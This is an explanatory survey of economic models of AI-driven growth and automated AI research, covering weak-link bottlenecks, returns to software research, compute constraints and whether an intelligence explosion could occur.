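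Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and in their January 2026 draft they named it as the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. That would reveal random errors, but not a consistent tendency to overstate the amount of automation in, say, 1957.

### Two simulations of the future

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function. Research takes a fixed share of output and produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. New ideas become harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. People improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a rate Jones and Tonetti chose by "introspection".

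In the first simulation, machines improve at their historical pace. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth.

Growth in the distant future depends on the last few tasks left to people. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to a low rate. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, and growth climbs very slowly toward 19 percent a year. The three paths look the same for about 75 years.

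The 19 percent figure comes from

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth of 1 percent and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of Φ is 0.95. If it were 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and at 1 or above growth would explode. Their data can't fix Φ precisely enough to tell these outcomes apart, so the slow start is a more reliable result than where growth ends up.

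The second simulation in the paper subtitled *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020, but the economy did not switch to this path then. If the switch came in 2026, each date would be about six years later.

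All these numbers have changed from draft to draft. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5, which gave the 134 percent loss, and they expected output in 2060 to be 19 percent above its trend. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave that February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at "around half". Jones's slides from May raise the slow simulation's gain by 2060 from 13 to 15 percent, and the fast simulation's growth in 2040 to 13 percent. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, the newer version lowers σ to 0.2. A lower σ slows growth if nothing else changes, so Jones and Tonetti must have revised other inputs too.

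### How well economists know σ

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti infer it from estimates of how easily capital replaces labor. They cite a large review that supports an average of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because firms give some tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital replace labor more easily than one task replaces another. The reasoning is sound, but it puts the upper limit anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and a limit of 0.7 allows far larger gains than a limit of 0.3.

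Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the share of national income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If tasks could easily replace one another, firms would have shifted toward the tasks that computers made cheap, and the share would have risen. They write that the decline is "exactly what" one would expect if σ were below 1.

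This decline is much smaller than a σ of 0.3 alone would produce. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, each doubling of computing power relative to output would cut their share of income by 80 percent. At 45 percent a year, the pace of desktop computers since the 1970s, computing power grows about 10,000-fold in 25 years. That growth should have pushed the share almost to zero, but the share fell by less than a third. Either σ is close to 1 (about 0.96 if computers gained no new uses), or computers kept taking on new tasks. The second explanation is surely a large part of the truth and fits Jones and Tonetti's theory, but it means we can't tell from the chart how far σ is below 1.

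Economists estimated σ from modest changes in costs, while the formula makes a third of the economy free. But σ only has to hold for increases in output of up to about tenfold. With a σ of 0.3, doubling the output of all cognitive tasks already raises GDP by 14 percent, and a tenfold increase gives almost the full 19 percent. Assuming that σ holds for a tenfold increase across a whole category of work is still a large extrapolation, but a much smaller one than assuming it holds for an infinite increase.

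### Working around a bottleneck

A scarce task becomes expensive, which gives firms a reason to find ways to avoid it. Jones and Tonetti's model includes some of this, since it keeps the list of tasks fixed but allows new procedures for each one. Farmers, for example, once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a tractor guided by GPS. As Coey pointed out, the model does not include research aimed at whichever tasks are holding production back.

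Coey also objects that in the model a person and a machine never do a task together. If AI helped an electrician find a fault sooner, the remaining human work would improve faster than 0.5 percent a year. Once everything else is plentiful, the rate at which this work improves determines growth. If that rate were 3 percent, an economy with 95 percent of its tasks automated would settle at 3 percent growth per person, which is faster than today.

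Jones and Tonetti would probably answer that finding the fault and replacing the wire are separate tasks, and that AI has automated the first. They treat computers the same way. A better computer improves only the tasks it does, and the worker benefits because those tasks complement the worker's own. This approach is consistent, but under it, AI that helps people with their work raises the automation rate, and the slow simulation takes its starting rate from the past.

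Bayesian Investor objects instead that some work may always need people, perhaps dementia care or professional sports, but an economy doesn't need that work to build more factories. In the model, every task is essential, so a shortage of caregivers limits total output. In reality, robots could keep making steel and chips even if no one had automated care.

GDP could grow slowly even if the number of machines grew explosively. If robots made manufactured goods extremely cheap, people would spend most of their income on whatever still needed human work, and further growth in manufacturing would add little to GDP. This is Baumol's cost disease. Weak links between the things people buy are therefore a better argument against explosive growth in GDP than against explosive growth in the number of machines.

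### Whether the computer industry is fast enough

Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to fall between them. In their data, automation is fastest in the computer industry, where machines take over 4.2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. But engineers designed that automation, mostly for particular tasks, and AI that could learn many kinds of work might spread much faster.

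If AI took over half of the remaining human tasks in five years, x would be about 14 percent a year. With a σ of 0.3, that implies growth of about 20 percent a year while that pace of automation lasted, if firms could build the machines. The Anthropic research institute's "extreme" scenario assumes roughly this pace of automation for office work. So the computer industry is a useful precedent but not an upper limit.

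Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects robots to match a typical person at general labor around 2030. The blog attributes the slow growth in Jones's model almost entirely to his low σ, which seems wrong. In the formula x / (1 − σ), raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases growth by 60 percent, while raising x from 1.7 to 14 percent increases it about eightfold. The blog is more convincing when it says that the automation rate and the arrival of general-purpose robots matter most. Its claim that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links is too strong, since scarce energy or land could then limit output in the same way.

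Jones gives two examples that suggest a slower pace. Self-driving cars performed well in a US government competition in 2005, and Jones notes that they are still spreading more than 20 years later. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job. Both cases show how long it can take to automate the last few tasks in an occupation. They are weaker evidence about AI that can also learn the rest of the job, because the early driving systems and scan readers could each do only one thing.

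## Automated research: feedback against diminishing returns

All the automation that Jones and Tonetti measured came from human researchers and engineers. If AI could do their work, better AI would produce more research, which would produce better AI. But ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances. Whether growth accelerates depends on which effect is stronger, and economists have had an equation for comparing them since 1995.

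### Why people have to do more and more research

The equation is the idea production function, in the form that Charles Jones gave it:

growth rate of technology = θ × E^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, E is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (Coey's φ equals 1 − β.) Technology can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that

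growth rate of technology = r × growth rate of research effort, where r = λ / β

The ratio r is called the returns to research. If r is 2, technology doubles twice each time research effort doubles. Economists call models built on this equation semi-endogenous, because growth comes from research inside the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research effort and its results for a range of industries, products and firms. In every case, effort had risen substantially and research productivity had fallen sharply. The paper's best-known example is Moore's law. Doubling chip density at the usual pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

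The same example shows that r can be high even where research is getting much harder. Chip density doubled about every two years, so it doubled roughly 21 times in the four decades after the early 1970s. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is about four doublings, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate that r is only about 0.32, so research effort must grow by about 3 percent to raise technology by 1 percent.

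If the number of researchers stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but much more slowly. Technology that kept growing by 1 percent a year would double in 70 years. With a fixed research workforce, a λ of 1 and a β of 3.1 (an r of 0.32), technology that starts at the same growth rate would take about 240 years to double. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Jones's equation rules out even exponential growth if the population is constant. In Jones's account, better technology allowed the population to grow, and the larger population kept technology growing, much as in the population-and-ideas loop.

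### When software does the research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Jones's equation gives a condition for an explosion in which only software improves.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, and the number of chips stays the same. Let A be the software's efficiency, or how much research a chip can do in a day. Doubling the efficiency doubles the research effort, so E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

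growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. In the table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
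|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 years | 37 years |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 7 weeks | 2.9 years |
| 1.4 | 15 days | 1.9 years |

The threshold matters less in the first few years than the word "explosion" suggests. With an r of 0.8, progress slows throughout, but software still becomes 1,000 times as efficient within ten years.

Automating research could also cause a one-time increase in the pace of progress, whatever the value of r, by suddenly adding many more researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Thousands of people do this work at the leading companies now. The estimate is based on OpenAI being able to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments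 of text) a day, and an AI system using roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. It assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Progress would not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, because 20 million can't all usefully work at once.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress might accelerate. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

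The 17-month figure is somewhat doubtful. With the same numbers, efficiency becomes infinite after 19 months, so the pace reaches tenfold shortly before the equation must stop applying. A λ of 1.40 also implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, while Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The time changes because the speed of acceleration depends on λ and β separately, although r alone determines whether progress accelerates.

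Ord adds that accelerating growth need not lead to a singularity. If each doubling of efficiency added the same amount to the growth rate, instead of multiplying it, the doublings might take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times keep getting shorter, but their sum grows without limit, so efficiency never becomes infinite. Jones's equation can't produce this kind of growth because it assumes, for convenience, that the growth rate is a power of A.

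He also calls the process a "labour explosion" because it produces more and more AI researchers without making any of them smarter. He suspects this makes the model a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on improving their intelligence.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

The basic way to estimate r is to divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that language models' efficiency doubles about every six months, the midpoint between eight months for training and about four for running them. The figure for running them includes the effect of falling hardware prices. Forethought concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an r above 1.

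The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarizes a study of Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it improves the program's play. The researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

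For AI itself, Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) measured effort by the number of published papers in each field. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead compared growth in efficiency with growth in the staff of AI companies. By his central estimates, efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which puts r just above 1.

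| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | – | Bloom and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Language models, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Computer vision, papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

The ranges cover 90 percent of the probability in Ho and Whitfill's rows and 95 percent in the others. Epoch AI also replicated the figure for the whole economy and got 0.25.

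Software research clearly has higher returns than research in general. On these numbers, its returns are about as likely to exceed 1 as not, and the highest estimate relies on some of the weakest data. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision research. If effort in those neighboring fields grew more slowly, the true r would be higher. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they could not check whether Jones's equation fits how progress varied over time.

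Other errors probably make the estimates too high. Computing power grew very quickly in the years the data cover, so some apparent software progress may have come from larger experiments or from methods that work well only at large scale. Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently AI systems are trained, while the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently they run. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

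METR (2026), in a note on a paper that two of its researchers co-wrote, calls the effect of more capable models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship. It describes the paper's parameter estimates as very loose and says it can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The table seems to support the same reading. Its data don't show that software could improve itself explosively, but any reason to dismiss the possibility has to come from elsewhere.

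### Four loops through the economy

Software research is only one way AI could feed back into its own improvement. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 study set the 30 percent threshold, has since worked with three economists on a model of the whole economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes research on software, research on hardware, research in general, and the production of goods and services.

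The amount of work that AI can do depends on three things multiplied together:

AI labor = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × spending on chips

An extra 1 percent of AI labor can raise each of them by an amount that depends on f, the share of people's tasks that AI has taken over in each part of the economy.

- In software research, AI does a share fS of the tasks, so research effort rises by fS percent. Software eventually improves by fS / βS percent.
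- In hardware research, the same reasoning gives chips that are fH / βH percent better for the money.
- In production, AI does a share fY of the workers' tasks. Output rises by fY percent once the economy has also built more ordinary capital, and spending on chips rises with it.
- In general research, technology improves by fA / βA percent. This raises output by fA / ((1 − α)βA) percent after capital has adjusted, where 1 − α is labor's share of income.

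If these four effects add up to more than 1 percent, each round of feedback is larger than the last. Growth therefore becomes explosive when

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Davidson and colleagues use a βS of 1, a βH of 0.2 and a βA of 3.1, with λ set to 1 throughout. These values correspond to an r of about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for the whole economy. With a labor share of 0.6, the last term is fA / 1.86, or 0.54 × fA.

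| Where AI takes over a share f of tasks | Sum of the terms | Share needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) × f = 7.54 × f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | (1 + 5) × f = 6 × f | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 × f | 100% |

The AK model is the special case in which machines do all the work in production and none in research. The sum is then exactly 1, and growth is steady instead of accelerating.

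Below the threshold, automation still raises growth. If the sum is 0.5, an extra 1 percent of AI labor leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25 percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their results, Davidson and colleagues write that automating 8 percent of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate. Just above the threshold, the feedback is so weak that output might take many decades to become infinite.

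Hardware accounts for two thirds of the sum when AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with a βH of 1, the threshold would rise from 13 to 28 percent. The low value of βH comes from the decades of Moore's law, when chip companies could keep shrinking transistors. If that period is over, the threshold is probably higher.

In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in each of the other three areas, and output becomes infinite within six years. By the condition above, software research contributes 1 and the other areas add 0.33, including 0.25 from hardware research, so the small amount of automation elsewhere takes the economy past the threshold. If r for software were 0.83, as estimated from computer chess, the sum would still be 1.16. It would fall below 1 only if r were under about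 0.67.

The six-year figure is much less certain. It counts from when AI has taken over all software research, so it doesn't include the time it takes to get there. Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to recent trends in AI progress and call it a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. The simulation also assumes that the tasks left to people never slow progress.

None of this departs from standard growth theory. If AI does none of the tasks, all four terms are zero, and the same model gives steady growth:

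growth of output per person = growth in the number of researchers / ((1 − α)βA)

With these parameters, output per person grows by 2 percent a year when the number of researchers grows by 3.7 percent. The equations produce the trend line for an economy in which people do all the research. Davidson and colleagues accept the equations but reject the trend line as a guide to an automated economy. Charles Jones introduced the idea production function and co-wrote the study of ideas getting harder to find. He and Tonetti use a version of the function in their simulation, in which growth barely rises. The two groups disagree mainly about how much the remaining human tasks limit output and how quickly AI will take them over.

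### Bottlenecks while automation continues

The 13 percent threshold depends on an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between tasks. Davidson and colleagues took this assumption from Joseph Zeira's model, which doesn't fit the past century of automation. The threshold is best read as the minimum that would apply in an economy without weak links.

If σ is below 1, the terms in the condition shrink as AI labor becomes abundant, so a sum that starts above 1 can fall below it and end the acceleration. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". They consider bottlenecks important, but argue that f also changes. If AI keeps taking over new tasks, people can concentrate on the few that are left, and growth can still become explosive if this happens fast enough.

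Tadepalli's model of AI research shows how fast that is. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at the research tasks it can do, and people do the rest. The most research they can produce together is

maximum research = L × (1 / human share of tasks)^(1 / (1 − σ))

where L is the amount of research people could do alone. With a σ of 0.3 and a human share of 10 percent, the maximum is 27 times what people could do alone. Halving the human share to 5 percent raises it to 72 times. A fixed set of human tasks sets a fixed limit, but the limit rises by a factor of 2.7 every time the human share halves.

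A software explosion then requires efficiency to improve fast enough to overcome diminishing returns, which is the condition that r exceeds 1. The share of tasks left to humans also has to shrink fast enough for the limit it sets to keep ahead of the rising difficulty of research. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

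No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate the share of this work that humans still do. He assumes that AI takes over tasks in order of how long they take people, shortest first, and that longer tasks become rarer following the same pattern as in METR's set of 96 tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that progress to better software and the rest to more computing power.

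On these numbers, the human share shrinks 3.45 times as fast as an explosion in AI research requires. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, but with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the figure would still be about 1.9. So if the time horizon is a good guide to which tasks AI can take over, a low σ alone isn't enough to prevent an explosion.

That is a large assumption, because METR's tasks are well defined and AI research often isn't. Figures from Anthropic allow a rough check. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The human share fell from 99 to 74 percent in those five months, a rate of about 50 percent a year. Tadepalli's condition requires 28 percent a year with a σ of 0.61, and 45 percent with a σ of 0.3. But if only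 46 percent of the decline came from better software, the relevant rate is about 27 percent a year, just short of the easier requirement and well short of the harder one. Five months of data from one company can't settle whether the second condition holds, but they make it look much less safe than the time horizons do.

Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of parameters from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. In 80 percent of the draws, efficiency was the tighter of the two limits. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving mattered more than all his other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

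## What could limit automated research

Automated research might not accelerate even if r is above 1, because the equation behind every estimate of r leaves out several possible limits. It assumes that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same percentage whether a field has a thousand researchers or a billion, but the gain could shrink as the field grows. The equation also has no separate term for the chips that experiments need or the months a training run can take.

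### Dividing the work among millions of researchers

Trammell (2026) concludes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. A research team that repeats another team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one, whereas a second identical car factory doubles the output of cars.

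Standard models allow for some duplication, but in them a large enough workforce can still make progress as fast as you like. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers joined a robot factory today, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore adds a limit:

useful research effort = the smaller of (researchers available, researchers who can usefully work at once)

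The limit rises with "parallelization technology," such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at the same time.

Whether progress accelerates now depends on how fast the limit rises. Take the r of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues used. Each time software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research has also become harder, so it takes 64 percent more researchers just to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate. With these numbers, Trammell's three cases look like this:

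| Rise in the number who can usefully work at once, per doubling of efficiency | Growth of technology |
|---|---|
| 100% or more | Accelerates as in the standard model |
| Between 64% and 100% | Accelerates, but more slowly |
| 64% | Stays exponential, perhaps at a higher rate than before automation |

Below 64 percent, growth would slow down.

Two things limit how fast automated research can go. First, many experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can run more experiments at once but can't shorten any of them. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating plans and learn from one another's results. AI systems should do this better than people because copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without any training. Trammell expects this to raise the limit a great deal, but only once. Copies of one model also tend to share the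 same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell believes it has usually risen fast enough in the past, and he still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Until someone runs that experiment, his argument is a good reason to distrust the dates in existing forecasts but weak evidence that progress won't accelerate.

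### How long each round takes

Waiting also matters in Ord's model, where AI improves in rounds, with each system helping to build its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. A singularity, in which capability becomes infinite by some date, requires infinitely many rounds before that date, so the generation time has to shrink toward zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a week, there is no singularity, however much each round improves the AI.

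A minimum length for each round doesn't necessarily end acceleration, because each round could still bring a larger percentage gain than the last. If every round brings the same percentage gain, growth accelerates only while the rounds are getting shorter, then becomes exponential at a faster rate than before. Ord considers this outcome quite plausible. For example, if each round doubles capability and takes six months, capability rises fourfold a year. If automation cut the rounds to one month and no further, capability would still grow exponentially, but by about 4,000-fold a year.

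Some rounds of improvement are already very short. By Ord's account, redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, while improving pretraining takes months and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines takes decades. But the short rounds improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so on their own they would soon run out of improvements to make. Forethought considers long training runs a major obstacle to a software explosion, but thinks there are plausible ways around it. For example, AI could make its own training faster. Ord accepts that this would shorten the rounds, but expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

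### Chips for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two with the same kind of function that economists use for capital and labor:

research effort^ρ = a × experiments^ρ + (1 − a) × thinking^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ measures how easily thinking can replace computing power for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed and AI can think as well as human researchers, the requirement for a software explosion depends on σ:

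| σ | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × thinking's share of research spending is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as the field advances |

An explosion that required ideas to get easier to find would be very hard to achieve. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. If two thirds of research spending goes on computing power, the returns to research, r, have to be above 3 for an explosion, and the highest central estimate for any field is 1.89. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adjusts for spending on computing power and finds that effective returns fall to about a third of the unadjusted figure, which puts them below 1.

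Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. If computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company should use σ percent more of it per researcher. Computing power became much cheaper over those years, and the companies bought so much more that it took a growing share of their spending. This gives a σ of 2.58, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

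Their other estimate assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If chips cost half as much but the largest model needs ten times the computing power, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies didn't replace them with more researchers. The estimated σ is −0.10, which is impossible because σ can't be negative, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

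The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs computing power in general or experiments at the scale of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if only raw computing power mattered, taking model size into account should not have changed the estimate. It did change, which favors the lower figure. But they had no yearly data on how companies split their chips between research and training, so they assumed that every company used one third as much for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

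Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, with 90 percent of the computing power for research and development going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias σ if the ratio stayed constant over time, but nobody knows whether it did. The higher estimate of σ is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

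Even if σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and chips, is below 1, research might accelerate for a long time before chips limited it. If thinking is half of research and chips are fixed, unlimited thinking would double research effort with a σ of 0.5, but would raise it roughly 300-fold with a σ of 0.89. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that how far software could improve before the bottleneck stops it depends crucially on σ, for which there is no good estimate.

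Better thinking could also make experiments more productive. If researchers could learn as much from a test a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many tests with the same resources. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed reduction in test size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

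Past software progress may have depended on growing computing power. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on how much computing power developers use. If only that 2.6-fold gain would have happened with a fixed number of chips, Tadepalli's central estimate of r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1. His model also leaves out experiments, so the share of his simulations that ended in an explosion, 49 percent, is probably too high.

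### Research steps left to people

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies the idea of weak links to research itself. Researchers' pay makes up about two thirds of US R&D spending, and machines, buildings and materials make up the rest. In the paper's main example, σ between research tasks is 0.5. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in a laboratory, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of that work, because the other half needs equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

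Taking over people's tasks has a much larger effect. If machines are infinitely productive, then

maximum speed-up = (1 / (2/3 × share of today's human tasks still left to people))²

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however intelligent it is. If it took over 60 percent, machines would also have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80 percent, about 10 times. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Taken at face value, that share would allow a speed-up of about four times.

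The evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes mainly from a study of research teams in hundreds of fields, which looked at differences between people, not machines. Jones adds that much faster computers haven't sped up economics by a comparable amount. He expects AI's effect to vary widely between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could speed them up enormously, while drug development and particle physics also need slow and expensive experiments.

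These initial speed-ups fade as ideas get harder to find, unless AI keeps taking over more tasks. The model also leaves out any effect of research on AI itself, so it can't show whether progress would accelerate. But even a small speed-up matters over a long period. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, a speed-up of 1.44, would make people about 50 times as rich in 150 years, instead of about 15 times.

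### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli's model requires AI to become more capable as well as cheaper to run. He explains that if research depended only on the number of researchers, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By Tadepalli's central estimates, a 6 percent reduction in the returns to making AI cheaper would be enough to prevent an explosion.

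AI needs to become both cheaper and more capable while people still have essential research to do, but perhaps not afterwards. Where AI can do all the research, as in the models that Ord examines, cheaper copies can be enough. Tadepalli's model also treats AI that is better than the best human at a task as if it were merely cheaper, so it leaves out the possibility that AI becomes far better than people at choosing which ideas to pursue.

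AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that improve algorithms "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". The feedback loop depends only on the narrow skills. This is realistic because developers find it easiest to train AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which include making a program run faster but not managing a hospital. Software progress could then accelerate without speeding up economic growth.

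Progress in AI research could come in short bursts if some parts improve faster than others. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power. If AI made one stage infinitely efficient and left the other unchanged, training as a whole would become only twice as efficient. The burst would end there unless AI also learned to improve the other stage.

### Easy gains first

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that can pick only the low apples on a tree. People are slower but can reach all of them:

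apples left = h × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort)

In this model, h is the share of the remaining discoveries that AI agents can make. If h is 40 percent, unlimited effort by the agents still leaves 60 percent of those discoveries unmade, and adding more agents of the same kind doesn't help. Progress jumps when a new AI model arrives, then returns to the rate that people can sustain until a better one can make more of the remaining discoveries.

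The evidence up to March 2026 fits this pattern fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11 percent. In a public competition to train a similar model quickly, 77 successive records reduced the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. AI systems received credit in four of the recent records, and the two that Cunningham and Shetty describe saved about 1 percent each. Muon, a new training method that people invented for the competition, saved 21 percent.

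These results describe the agents of early 2026, and the model implies that later agents will be able to make harder improvements. Whether the process sustains itself depends on how many improvements are only slightly too hard for current agents. If doubling the length of task that agents can do leads to more than another doubling in the next generation, progress accelerates without human help. Nobody knows how the difficulty of the remaining improvements is distributed, so the model explains why early gains can be misleading but doesn't predict that gains will stop.

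In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that AI self-improvement will slow down. He says easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problems, not the researchers, so replacing people with machines can't prevent it. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

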